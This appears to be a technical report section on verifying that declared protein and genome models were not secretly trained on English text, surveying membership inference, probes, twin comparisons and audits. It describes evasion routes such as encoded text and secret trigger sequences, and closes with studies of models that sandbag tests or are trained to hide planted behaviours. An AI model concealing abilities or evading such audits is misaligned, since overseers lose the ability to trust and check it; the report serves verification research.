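The training data for Evo 2, a genuine DNA model, contained more than the four DNA letters. Brixi and colleagues used lower-case letters to mark repetitive DNA during the first three trillion tokens, and "@" and "#" to join fragments. In the last stage of training, they also inserted labels that spelled out the names of an organism's biological groups in capitals. The label for the bacterium *E. coli* is 126 characters long and takes up about 0.1 per cent of the sequence when inserted once every 131,072 positions. The loss excludes these labels, so the model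 learns to use them but not to write them. A filter that allowed only A, C, G and T would have flagged this run, and relaxing it to admit the labels would let in every capital letter they use.

### What a tokenizer reveals about its own training

Many tokenizers learn their vocabulary from data by byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats. On English text, it might merge "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". The ordered list of merges therefore records which pairs were common in the data.

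Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from this list to the mixture of data. They took samples of each kind of data that might be present and counted the pairs in every sample at each step. The pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common in the whole mixture as any other pair:

Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(any other pair)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of data type i, and cᵢ is the count in its sample. Thousands of merges give very many such inequalities, and a standard optimisation program finds the shares that violate them least.

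Hayase and colleagues estimated each language's share of a tokenizer's training data with a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points on mixtures of five languages, compared with 20 points for random guessing. For mixtures of five types of English text and code, such as books and web pages, the typical error was 1.3 points. The method depends on suitable samples. Using Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

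The result describes the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. Llama 3's tokenizer took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own. For the original Llama, Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 23 per cent of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta reported that they made up 4.5 per cent of the model's. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture.

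A protein model whose tokens are single amino acids has no merges to analyse, but DNABERT-2 and METAGENE-1 do, and English words among their merges would be suspicious. For a declared run with such a tokenizer, the verifier could retrain the tokenizer on the committed data and check that the same merges result, rather than infer the tokenizer's training data from its merges. A match would confirm that the tokenizer came from the committed data, but not that the model was then trained on the same data.

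### Tokens the model never saw

The embedding table contains more direct evidence of the model's training data. If the table is separate from the output layer, the row for a token that never appears in the input gets no training signal, so it stays at its starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a common setting that slightly reduces the weights at every step. In the output layer, the rows of unused tokens all move in a similar direction.

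Land and Bartolo used these patterns to find under-trained tokens in language models. For OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, their measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data, over ten orders of magnitude. They could also detect a mismatch between a model's tokenizer and its training data. Among the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in each model, they confirmed 67 as under-trained in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data.

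They did not test scientific models, but the idea suits a small vocabulary. ESMC's embedding table has 64 rows. The symbols in Meta's file, the markers and a separator between protein chains fill 33 of them. That apparently leaves 31 spare rows, enough for a lower-case alphabet and some punctuation. If the verifier has regenerated the starting weights from the seed and the run applied no weight decay to the table, every unused row should still have exactly its starting values. A change in a spare row would show that the model had been trained on something outside the declared format. A developer could reset the row before handing over the weights, but the final checkpoint would then not match an exact replay of the run.

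The test cannot detect text written in the declared symbols. It would still be useful for a byte-level genome model, because ordinary prose would train the rows for the space, the comma and most lower-case letters, which do not appear in DNA sequences.

### How much carries over from one kind of sequence to another

A developer can also replace a model's input and output layers after training. In the six-billion-weight ESMC, the embedding table and matching output layer contain about 330,000 weights, or 0.005 per cent of the model. To turn it into a text model, the developer could replace both with new layers for a text vocabulary and continue training on English. Whether this saves much computation compared with starting from random weights depends on how much of what the middle layers learned from proteins is useful for language.

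Small experiments suggest very little. Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, trained models with 110 million weights on various kinds of data and then adapted them to eight English tasks. The average scores were:

| First stage of training | Average score on English tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Amino acids | 0.55 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 |
| Artificial nested sequences | 0.66 |
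| Kannada, a language of southern India | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Chiang and Lee tested whether the amino-acid model did badly because it had trained so few rows of its embedding table. Copying the trained rows over the unused ones greatly improved a model trained on artificial sequences with a similarly small vocabulary, but did not help the amino-acid model.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a small GPT-2 model. They trained it first on Swiss-Prot proteins or other data, reset the embedding table, and then trained it on English, Dutch and Chinese. Training on proteins first reduced the later loss slightly, about as much as training on random numbers did. Piano music and artificial grammars helped more. The best of these models needed about 60 per cent as many tokens to match a model with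 no first stage, so resetting the embedding table had not erased what the middle layers had learned. English Wikipedia helped far more than any of the other data, and it was the only first stage that clearly improved scores on language tests.

These models were tiny compared with one trained in a 10²⁴ FLOP protein run, and larger ones might learn something more general. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained models with 400 million to three billion weights, first on patterns generated by simple rules and then on language. The first stage made the language training up to 1.6 times faster.

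Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 also has a more general skill, learning abstract rules from examples. They wrote eight-bit strings in DNA letters instead of 0s and 1s, gave Evo 2 examples of a rule such as reversing the string, and asked it to apply the rule to a new string. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 were right more than 40 per cent of the time across 100 rules. The largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 14 billion weights, was right nearly 35 per cent of the time on the same rules written in arbitrary digits. They warn that this unfamiliar format may have favoured Evo 2, so they treat the result as proof that the skill exists, not as a ranking of the models. The result shows that a model can do abstract tasks through an interface built for DNA, though learning a short rule from examples is far simpler than understanding English.

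The experiments suggest that a model trained only on proteins gives a developer little head start in building a language model. But if text was hidden in the protein data, the middle layers may already have learned language, and replacing the interface could make that ability much easier to use. The finished model's format looks the same in both cases.

### Which formats are good evidence

Data on a fixed physical grid is the strongest evidence of domain. Each number in a weather map belongs to a known place, quantity and time, and other countries keep their own records of the same weather, so a verifier can check the content as well as the format. If a developer encoded sentences as temperatures, the values would not match those records or vary smoothly from one point to the next. Medical images are also grids, but they are weaker evidence because a scanned page of text is an image too,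 and nobody else has a copy of a private hospital's scans to check them against.

An amino-acid vocabulary is moderate evidence of a model's domain. It rules out careless additions of ordinary text to the training data and makes training on text take more compute, but the verifier has no independent record to compare with a company's private sequences. A byte-level format is almost no evidence of domain, although a developer who uses one may really be training the genome model it declared.

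A large text vocabulary in a model declared as narrow justifies closer inspection, but it can have an innocent explanation. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) connected a frozen protein model to Qwen3 text models through a small trained layer. The combined system could take a protein and a written question as input and answer with standard codes for the protein's function. Inspectors who screened by vocabulary would flag this system, and they would be right to ask about the language model inside it. The same screen would pass a protein model that had trained on English written in a two-letter code, so a small vocabulary doesn't justify skipping the data inspection or the replay.

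## Testing a finished model for undeclared training data

A developer can encode English text in the symbols a protein model is permitted to use, but training on that text still changes the model's weights. A verifier can therefore look for traces of it in the finished model, even without a training transcript. Membership inference tests whether a given item, such as a web page, was in the training data, and dataset inference does the same for a whole collection. Researchers developed both methods mainly for privacy and copyright disputes, in which the accuser already knows which text to look for, whereas a verifier usually doesn't.

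### Scoring a single item

Like the memorisation tests between checkpoints, the simplest test relies on a model having a lower loss on items it has trained on. The tester flags the suspect item if its loss falls below a threshold. This goes wrong with predictable text, because a model can have a low loss on a list of weekdays without ever having trained on the page that contains it. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe several ways to correct for this. One divides the model's score by the item's compressed size, which is small for predictable text. Another, Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens and averages only the least likely ones, for example the bottom 20 per cent. The most direct correction uses a reference model that did not train on the item:

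score = loss in the reference model − loss in the tested model

If the item is merely easy, both losses are low and the score stays near zero.

Tests based on the loss need the model's probabilities. If a developer provides only text outputs, the tester can give the model the start of a document, collect many continuations and measure how much they overlap with the rest of the document. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that this often works as well as loss-based tests, though it works less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

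Researchers usually report a test's quality as its AUC, the probability that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On a popular benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Min-K% reached about 0.7. The benchmark's training items came from articles written before the models were trained and its other items came from articles written in 2023 or later, so the two groups also differed in date.

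Maini and colleagues showed that the date explained the result. When they drew both groups from the same collection of Wikipedia text, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they then replaced the training items with older articles that the model had never trained on, the AUC returned to 0.7, so the test had separated old articles from new ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how Das and colleagues scored highly on such benchmarks with classifiers that did not use the model at all. It also cites Duan and colleagues, who used matched groups and found performance barely above chance on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They attributed this partly to the size of the training data, most of which a large language model sees only about once.

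### Adding up weak signals

A signal too weak to settle one case can still settle a thousand together. In dataset inference, the tester needs a suspect set and a comparison set of similar items that the model cannot have trained on. The method of Maini and colleagues has four steps:

1. The tester splits each set in half.
2. On the first halves, it computes 52 membership scores for every item.
3. It fits a formula that weights the scores so as to separate suspect items from comparison items as well as possible.
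4. It applies the formula to the second halves and tests whether the two averages differ.

If higher values mean stronger evidence of training, the last step uses the statistic

t = (average of suspect set − average of comparison set) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. Suppose the averages are 0.52 and 0.50 and both standard deviations are 0.2. With 100 items in each set, t is 0.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 24 per cent of the time. With 1,000 items in each set, t is 2.2 and the probability is about 1.3 per cent.

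Maini and colleagues tested this method on Pythia models and the 20 parts of the Pile, the text collection they were trained on. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. When they compared two sets that the model had not trained on, the p-value was always above 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 is too loose for a verifier that tests many candidate collections.

Adding more items also makes the problem of mismatched sets worse. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) proves that if the two averages differ at all, for whatever reason, the p-value shrinks as the sets grow. In the example above, 10,000 items in each set would give a t of 7.1 and a p-value below one in a trillion, even if the gap of 0.02 came entirely from a difference in the items' dates. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*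 (2025) shows that ordinary dataset inference wrongly flagged sets the model had not trained on, and proposes generating an artificial comparison set instead. The tester must then make sure the artificial text resembles the suspect text closely enough.

### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

To measure how much evidence one exposure leaves, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they trained on the documents in question. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created such a pair from OLMo 2 1B, a language model with one billion weights. Its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their exact order. The model trains on four trillion tokens in its main stage and 50 billion in a second stage. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second stage but replaced the data in 0.2 per cent of the slots with their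 own documents. The other model in the pair came from the institute's run, which used the original data in those slots.

The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. Most of the chosen documents went in once, but some papers went in up to 32 times.

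The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. The researchers measured how much lower the loss on each inserted document was in their model than in the twin, then subtracted the same figure for its partner. The difference was positive in 85.4 per cent of pairs and averaged 0.0221 per token. Its standard deviation was 0.0309, larger than the average, so a single document provides little evidence.

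With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one per cent of the documents left out, the test caught 3.8 per cent of those inserted. Dividing each score by its estimated error raised the share caught to 8.8 per cent. If only one document in 500 had been in the training data, the test without this adjustment would be wrong about more than 99 per cent of the documents it flagged.

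Long papers were the hardest to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the simpler test caught 52 per cent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of full arXiv papers, although the average effect was about the same. Scoring more than the first 4,096 tokens of a paper added almost nothing, because most of the uncertainty came from differences between papers. Repeated exposure made a much larger difference:

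| Times inserted | Average effect per token | arXiv papers detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

Each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs, so these detection rates are rough. At 32 insertions, the effect reached 0.73 and the test detected all 40 papers.

Groups of documents gave much stronger evidence. For matched pairs, the statistic is

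t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

With 13 pairs, the average result gives t = 0.0221 ÷ (0.0309 ÷ √13) ≈ 2.6. If training had no effect, t would exceed 1.8 only five per cent of the time. Results vary between groups of 13, and t exceeds 1.8 in about 80 per cent of them. With 50 pairs, the average result gives t ≈ 5.1. Banaei and colleagues conclude that a few dozen documents can support a claim about a whole corpus if the tester has a good reference model and comparable documents from outside the training data.

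| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data and method, different random order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before the second stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| None | At most 0.566 | Not reported |

In a declared run, the verifier can use the developer's checkpoints as the weaker kind of reference with no extra work. To get a stronger one, the verifier would have to repeat the training on the declared data, which would already reveal the undeclared data without a membership test.

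The traces fade as training continues. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had at most 21 per cent of their peak effect left at the end. They were still about as detectable in the final model as later ones, because the learning rate was higher when the model was trained on them and their initial effect was larger. After the instruction training that turns OLMo into a chatbot, 89 per cent of the average effect remained. Nobody has shown how well traces of text would survive weeks of training on proteins.

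### Relatives of the training data

Banaei and colleagues' model also had a lower loss than its twin on arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. The difference was 0.042 per token, and inserting a particular paper once lowered the loss on that paper by only a further 0.023. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model had probably improved on arXiv papers in general, although small differences in how the two runs used their hardware may have contributed. When the researchers compared 13 left-out papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

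Near-copies cause the same error on a smaller scale. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, reported that tests often flag close neighbours of training items. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the effect by independently varying whether the training data included the exact record and whether it included a near-duplicate. They used 200 families of similar news articles, such as agency stories that several outlets had published with small edits, and further trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights.

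In one experiment, the test's threshold was set to give one per cent false alarms on records that were absent from the training data and had no near-duplicates there. When a near-duplicate was in the data but the original was not, the test wrongly flagged the original 99.7 per cent of the time. In a second experiment with Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the false alarm rate from 1.4 to 81 per cent. Removing articles above a set level of similarity and retraining did not solve the problem, because related articles below that level remained. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original had much less effect, raising the false alarm rate from the intended five per cent to ten.

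This is a serious defect for an author who wants to prove that a developer used her own copy of an article. It matters less to the verifier of a protein run, because any copy of an English news story would violate the declaration. Liu and colleagues could still reliably detect whether a family was present, with an AUC of 0.98. The improvement on related arXiv papers may even help a verifier, because it could reveal training on a type of text when the verifier had guessed the wrong documents.

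Near-copies matter more when the declaration excludes certain proteins, such as those of dangerous viruses. Evolution produces families of similar sequences, so a model trained only on permitted relatives of a forbidden protein could look as if it had trained on the protein itself.

### Bounding the false alarm rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that ordinary membership tests cannot support an accusation at all, because nobody can bound their false alarm rate. For a suspect item x, the accuser needs to know:

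false alarm rate = probability that the test flags x in a model trained without x

The accuser would have to train the model many times without x to measure this. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the runs. Researchers therefore test other items on the one model they have, but Zhang and colleagues find fault with each way of choosing those items. Items from after the training date differ from older ones. Items from just before and just after that date are more alike, but developers' stated dates are unreliable, and the method cannot test older data.

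Maini and colleagues had suggested comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that publishing a text changes what else is in the training data. If J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the Harry Potter version a lower loss, because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

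The objection is weaker for a declared run. The developer has named all the training data, so the verifier could, in principle, train several copies on only that data and count how often the test flags them. Each copy would take as much compute as the original, though, and a single exact replay would be better evidence. Smaller copies would be practical to train, but the false alarm rate might change with model size.

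Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long passages that the model reproduces, watermarks, and random markers, also called canaries. To use a marker, a publisher draws a string at random from a set of possible strings and hides it in a document before anyone collects the data. Later, the tester ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss and counts the result as positive if the real one is among the k lowest. Then

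false alarm rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

If a publisher draws a marker at random from 1,000 possible strings and that marker ranks first in the test, the false alarm rate is at most 0.1 per cent. This bound holds for any model, because a model that never encountered the marker cannot depend on which string the publisher drew. The marker must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

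A watermark spreads the random choice through ordinary text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses a secret selection of word pairs and checks whether the selected pairs occur together unusually often in the model's outputs. Its guarantee on false alarms holds because the selection is random. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses watermarked rephrasings and tests them on sets that each made up less than 0.001 per cent of a 6.7-billion-token training corpus. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) designs its test to keep the p-values valid even if an existing model happens to favour a particular watermark key.

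A state could put markers on its websites today and might catch a developer that trained on a recent copy of the web. But older copies have no markers, and private text collections have them only if their owners added them. A developer that expects markers could remove them or rewrite the text. Markers may be more useful inside the declared dataset. The verifier could add random protein sequences before training, hold back others drawn in the same way, and later check whether the test can distinguish the two sets. This would show how sensitive the test is on that model, although English text might leave a stronger or weaker trace than random proteins.

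### Results on scientific and other non-text models

Most of the evidence on models other than language models comes from genome models. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, further trained four DNA models on 1,000 short sequences each and obtained AUCs between 0.70 and 0.79. They also planted random sequences of 64 letters among real DNA. They recovered every planted sequence from Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, after a single insertion, but only 12 to 15 per cent from DNABERT-2, even after 20 insertions. Such small datasets make memorisation easy, so these results are weak evidence about a model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens.

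Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the released seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*. They selected 888 groups of similar outputs, of which 85 matched at least 500 letters of a training sequence. Related genomes share long stretches of DNA, so a match does not show that the model had memorised that record. Mao and colleagues kept 22 results that each matched only one record in the data they searched. Eleven remained after they excluded sequences more than about 99 per cent identical to a related sequence in the collection that supplied the prompts, and four remained when they lowered that threshold to 98 per cent.

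*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of single recordings did little better than guessing on three of four audio models. The exception, TANGO, was trained on only 46,000 clips. Dataset inference worked on all four models but needed 20 clips for TANGO, 300 for two of the others and 900 for the last.

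Models for tables of data, such as customer records, can train on thousands of separate tables, so it makes sense to test for whole tables. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, combined hundreds of weak signals to detect whether a table was in the training data, and reached an AUC of up to 0.99, depending on the model. Their test for outside auditors needs no examples of training data. It uses the model's responses to tables outside the training data as a baseline and flags tables that produce unusual responses.

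No published study appears to have tried dataset inference on a large protein or weather model, or to have searched any scientific model for traces of ordinary text.

### Looking for text in a protein model

The verifier of the protein run has to test for a specific corpus, such as Wikipedia or a collection of novels, and a developer that trained on something else may pass. The verifier also has to guess what form the text took in training. In an exploratory comparison, Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of papers and scored text extracted from the PDFs. Only about a third of the effect remained, and a developer that rewrites English as pairs of amino-acid letters changes the form far more. A negative result therefore shows only that the test found no trace of that corpus in that form.

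A broader comparison avoids having to choose a corpus. The verifier writes English passages in the model's symbols, makes a second version of each with the letters in random order, and compares the losses:

advantage = loss on the shuffled passage − loss on the real passage

Both versions contain the same letters, so letter frequencies alone would not help a model do better on one than the other. A model that had learned even a little English would do better on the real version, because H often follows T and U nearly always follows Q. The test does not depend on which English documents the developer used or whether the verifier has copies of them.

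A negative result is much more informative for a protein model than for a text model. Every English text model has a large advantage on English, so failing to find one corpus in its training data leaves thousands of others it could have trained on. If a protein model has no advantage on English, it probably did not train on much English in the form tested.

The verifier can measure the advantage precisely. If it varied by 0.05 per letter from one passage to the next, 10,000 passages would give the average to within about 0.001. But measurements this precise might also detect a small advantage in a model trained only on its declared data. For example, real English repeats whole words, and a protein model can learn to exploit repetition because proteins contain repeated segments. The verifier should therefore compare the size of the advantage with that of protein models whose training it has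 checked, and use only passages without such repetition where it can.

It would also need to know how large an advantage to expect from a dishonest run. Researchers could train small protein models on data containing one and ten per cent text and measure the advantage at the end, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The test would have to include models trained on the text early and then only on proteins.

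A developer could still evade the test by using an encoding that the verifier did not try, or by training the model to use its English only after a secret opening sequence. The verifier can test the obvious encodings, including plain capitals and common two-letter codes, and repeat the comparison in other languages and in computer code, but it cannot try every encoding. If the developer has handed over checkpoints, the verifier can run the same comparison on each of them, which might catch text that later training had partly erased.

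## Probing checkpoints for capabilities outside the declared domain

Besides measuring how well a protein model predicts English, a verifier with access to checkpoints can give the model tasks from outside its declared domain, search its internal calculations for signs of language, and train it briefly on text to see how fast it learns. Like the comparison of real and shuffled passages, these methods test for an ability rather than a particular corpus.

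### Tasks, loss and probes

An inspector could test a declared protein model by writing English sentences, sums or computer code in amino-acid letters, leaving gaps and checking how the model fills them. As with the loss comparison, a test that uses the wrong encoding could miss a real ability. A good score isn't always evidence of undeclared training data. Evo 2, which was trained on genomes, learned to apply abstract rules to strings of DNA letters. The inspector therefore has to give the same tasks to protein models with a known training history for comparison.

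Loss on ordinary text is a more sensitive measure, because a model can get slightly better at predicting letters long before it can complete a sentence. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that guesses evenly among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4, and one that guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20.

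A probe looks for information that is present inside the model but doesn't show in its output. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. The verifier leaves the model's weights alone and fits a simple formula to the activations of one layer:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations. The verifier chooses w₁ to wₙ and b to fit labelled examples, such as real and shuffled English sentences. If the estimate is also accurate on new examples, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of example. Some of that accuracy may come from the labelled examples, so the verifier should fit the same probe to a model that cannot have the ability and compare the scores.

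### Two biological models with data left out

Developers of biological models have already run similar tests to show that a model lacked an ability. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, a public 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, left some viral data out of training as a safety measure.

Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had a high perplexity on the kind of genome they had excluded from its training data. Its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the sequences it generated for such proteins were effectively random. These results are consistent with the declared omission, but they don't show how much the omission affected the model, because there was no version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded genomes for comparison.

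Hayes and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained a twin of ESM3-open with the same amount of compute and no data removed:

| Test | Twin with all the data | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (correlation with measurements) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (same measure) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (accuracy from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

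A correlation of 0.17 is no better than a standard table of amino-acid substitutions achieves. Hayes and colleagues concluded that ESM3-open contained essentially no information about how the tested viral proteins had evolved. Yet it predicted their structures nearly as well as the twin did, presumably because it had learned most of what it needed from other proteins. An inspector who tested only structure prediction would have seen little sign that anything was missing.

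A successful probe can also lead a verifier to accuse an honest developer of training on undeclared viral data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2, whose training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, on mutations in viral proteins. The model's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with the measurements. A probe reached 0.159 on a slightly smaller set, about as high as a protein model trained without the omission. Evo 2's probe score was 53 per cent higher than that of a Llama language model with the same number of layers and the same width, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10. A model built for text could therefore produce nearly two thirds of the correlation. The paper attributes the rest to knowledge that Evo 2 acquired despite the omission.

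Later studies also examined whether further training could restore the missing abilities. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Evo 2 on the excluded kind of data and a control copy on a permitted kind of viral data. On 12 held-out genomes, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55 in the first copy and to 3.73 in the control, but the difference between the copies was not statistically significant. On a separate prediction task, the first copy did slightly better than chance and the control did not. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 recovered quickly on close relatives of the new training data, but weakly or not at all on more distant ones.

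*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete comparison. The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, and the gap grew with model size, while results on other proteins barely changed. Further training on the missing data closed nearly all of the gap. Even in the case that needed the most compute, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.4 per cent of the 6ND estimate for the original training. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so the differences between sizes are less certain.

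These models had never trained on viral proteins, but they learned them quickly because they had already learned a lot from other proteins. Fast learning is therefore weak evidence of earlier exposure when the new data resemble the declared data. English resembles proteins much less, but a verifier still needs to know how fast a model trained only on proteins would learn it.

### Comparing a checkpoint with a random twin

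Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, developed a measure of how much earlier training helps a model learn a new kind of data. They calculated how much of the new data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss if it started from scratch. A verifier could apply the idea to a checkpoint as follows:

1. The verifier builds a twin with the same architecture but random weights.
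2. It gives both models identical new input and output layers for ordinary text.
3. It trains both on the same English passages in the same order, and regularly measures their loss on other passages.
4. It picks a target loss and notes how many tokens each model needed to reach it.
5. It calculates the checkpoint's head start, R = tokens the twin needed ÷ tokens the checkpoint needed.
6. It repeats the procedure with several protein models of the same design that it knows to be honest.

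If the twin needs 200 million tokens and the checkpoint 100 million, R is 2, and the earlier training was worth 100 million tokens of English. Some of that head start may come from proteins. In the small experiments by Chiang and Lee and by Veitsman and colleagues, protein training helped very little with language, but larger models might benefit more. The verifier therefore compares the checkpoint with the honest models:

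t = (ln R − average ln R of the honest models) ÷ (s × √(1 + 1/m))

Here m is the number of honest models and s is the standard deviation of ln R among them. Suppose five honest models have an average ln R of 0.18 (a head start of about 1.2) and s is 0.1. A checkpoint with an R of 2 has a t of 4.7. If ln R follows a bell curve, an honest model would score that high only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

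A checkpoint may learn faster than its random twin only because training changed the typical size of the weights in each layer. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tested for this in language models, using a control with random weights that had the same average and spread in each layer as the trained model's. A verifier could add a second twin of this kind and measure how much of the checkpoint's head start remains.

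The comparison takes little compute. Training a ten-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.006 per cent of the example protein run. Obtaining honest models of the same size is much harder, since training each one would take as much compute as the declared run. The verifier could use smaller models and extrapolate, because Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of earlier training changes predictably with model size and the amount of new data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates a "transfer gap" between two kinds of data, which determines how efficient further training can become with unlimited earlier training data. Measuring that gap between proteins and English could indicate the largest head start to expect from an honest model.

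No published study appears to have tried this comparison on a protein model with hidden text in its training data. We therefore don't know how large a head start a model would get from data containing one or ten per cent English, or how much encoding the English would reduce that head start. The comparison also requires the weights and creates a small language model, so the verifier would have to run it on a machine that both sides trust and then delete that model.

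### Checkpoints at unpredictable times

A developer can hide a capability from inspectors who test only the final model. For example, it could train on text early in the run, save a private copy of the weights, and then train on proteins until the model has lost most of its language ability. Testing a checkpoint saved soon after the text training would reveal that ability.

MIRI's draft agreement lets inspectors request checkpoints at any time. They should choose the times at random and give no advance notice, because a developer that knew the schedule could train on undeclared text between two inspections. The developer would have to hash the current weights immediately, so that it could not first remove undeclared capabilities from them. It could still try to submit a checkpoint from a different run, so the verifier also has to replay some of the training between the requested checkpoints.

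The formula for random replays also applies here. If a test can detect the ability during a fifth of the run, 14 random checkpoints have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one from that period. The verifier should again draw each moment independently.

A series of checkpoints also shows how an ability develops. In the 650-million-weight models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the gap between the versions trained with and without viral proteins grew at every checkpoint through the 150,000 steps, and the three-billion-weight models showed the same trend. Text spread evenly through a run might likewise be easiest to detect near the end. If the developer concentrated the text in one period, the ability might jump between two checkpoints, and the verifier would then know which segment to replay. Probing the declared checkpoints does not reveal text training on a private copy of one.

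### Blind auditing experiments

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a language model for a planted objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The experiment did not test how often auditors would wrongly accuse an honest developer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish models that conceal ability from honest ones. At the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, one team prepared five language models, two of which concealed some of their ability during tests. Another team had to identify those two, and could question the models, read their activations and compare them with a weaker model known to be honest. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five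 correctly, missing one of the concealing models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. Probes correctly flagged one concealing model but also raised false alarms.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to the relevant test brought out the concealing models' full ability, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove concealment. A verifier using the twin comparison would face the same problem if it had no honest models as a baseline. Training on other tasks did not reliably expose the hidden ability, which suggests that a verifier should try several languages and computer code as well as English. Taylor and colleagues tested too few models, with only one auditing team, to estimate general error rates.

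In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run many more trials. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but did worse overall, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

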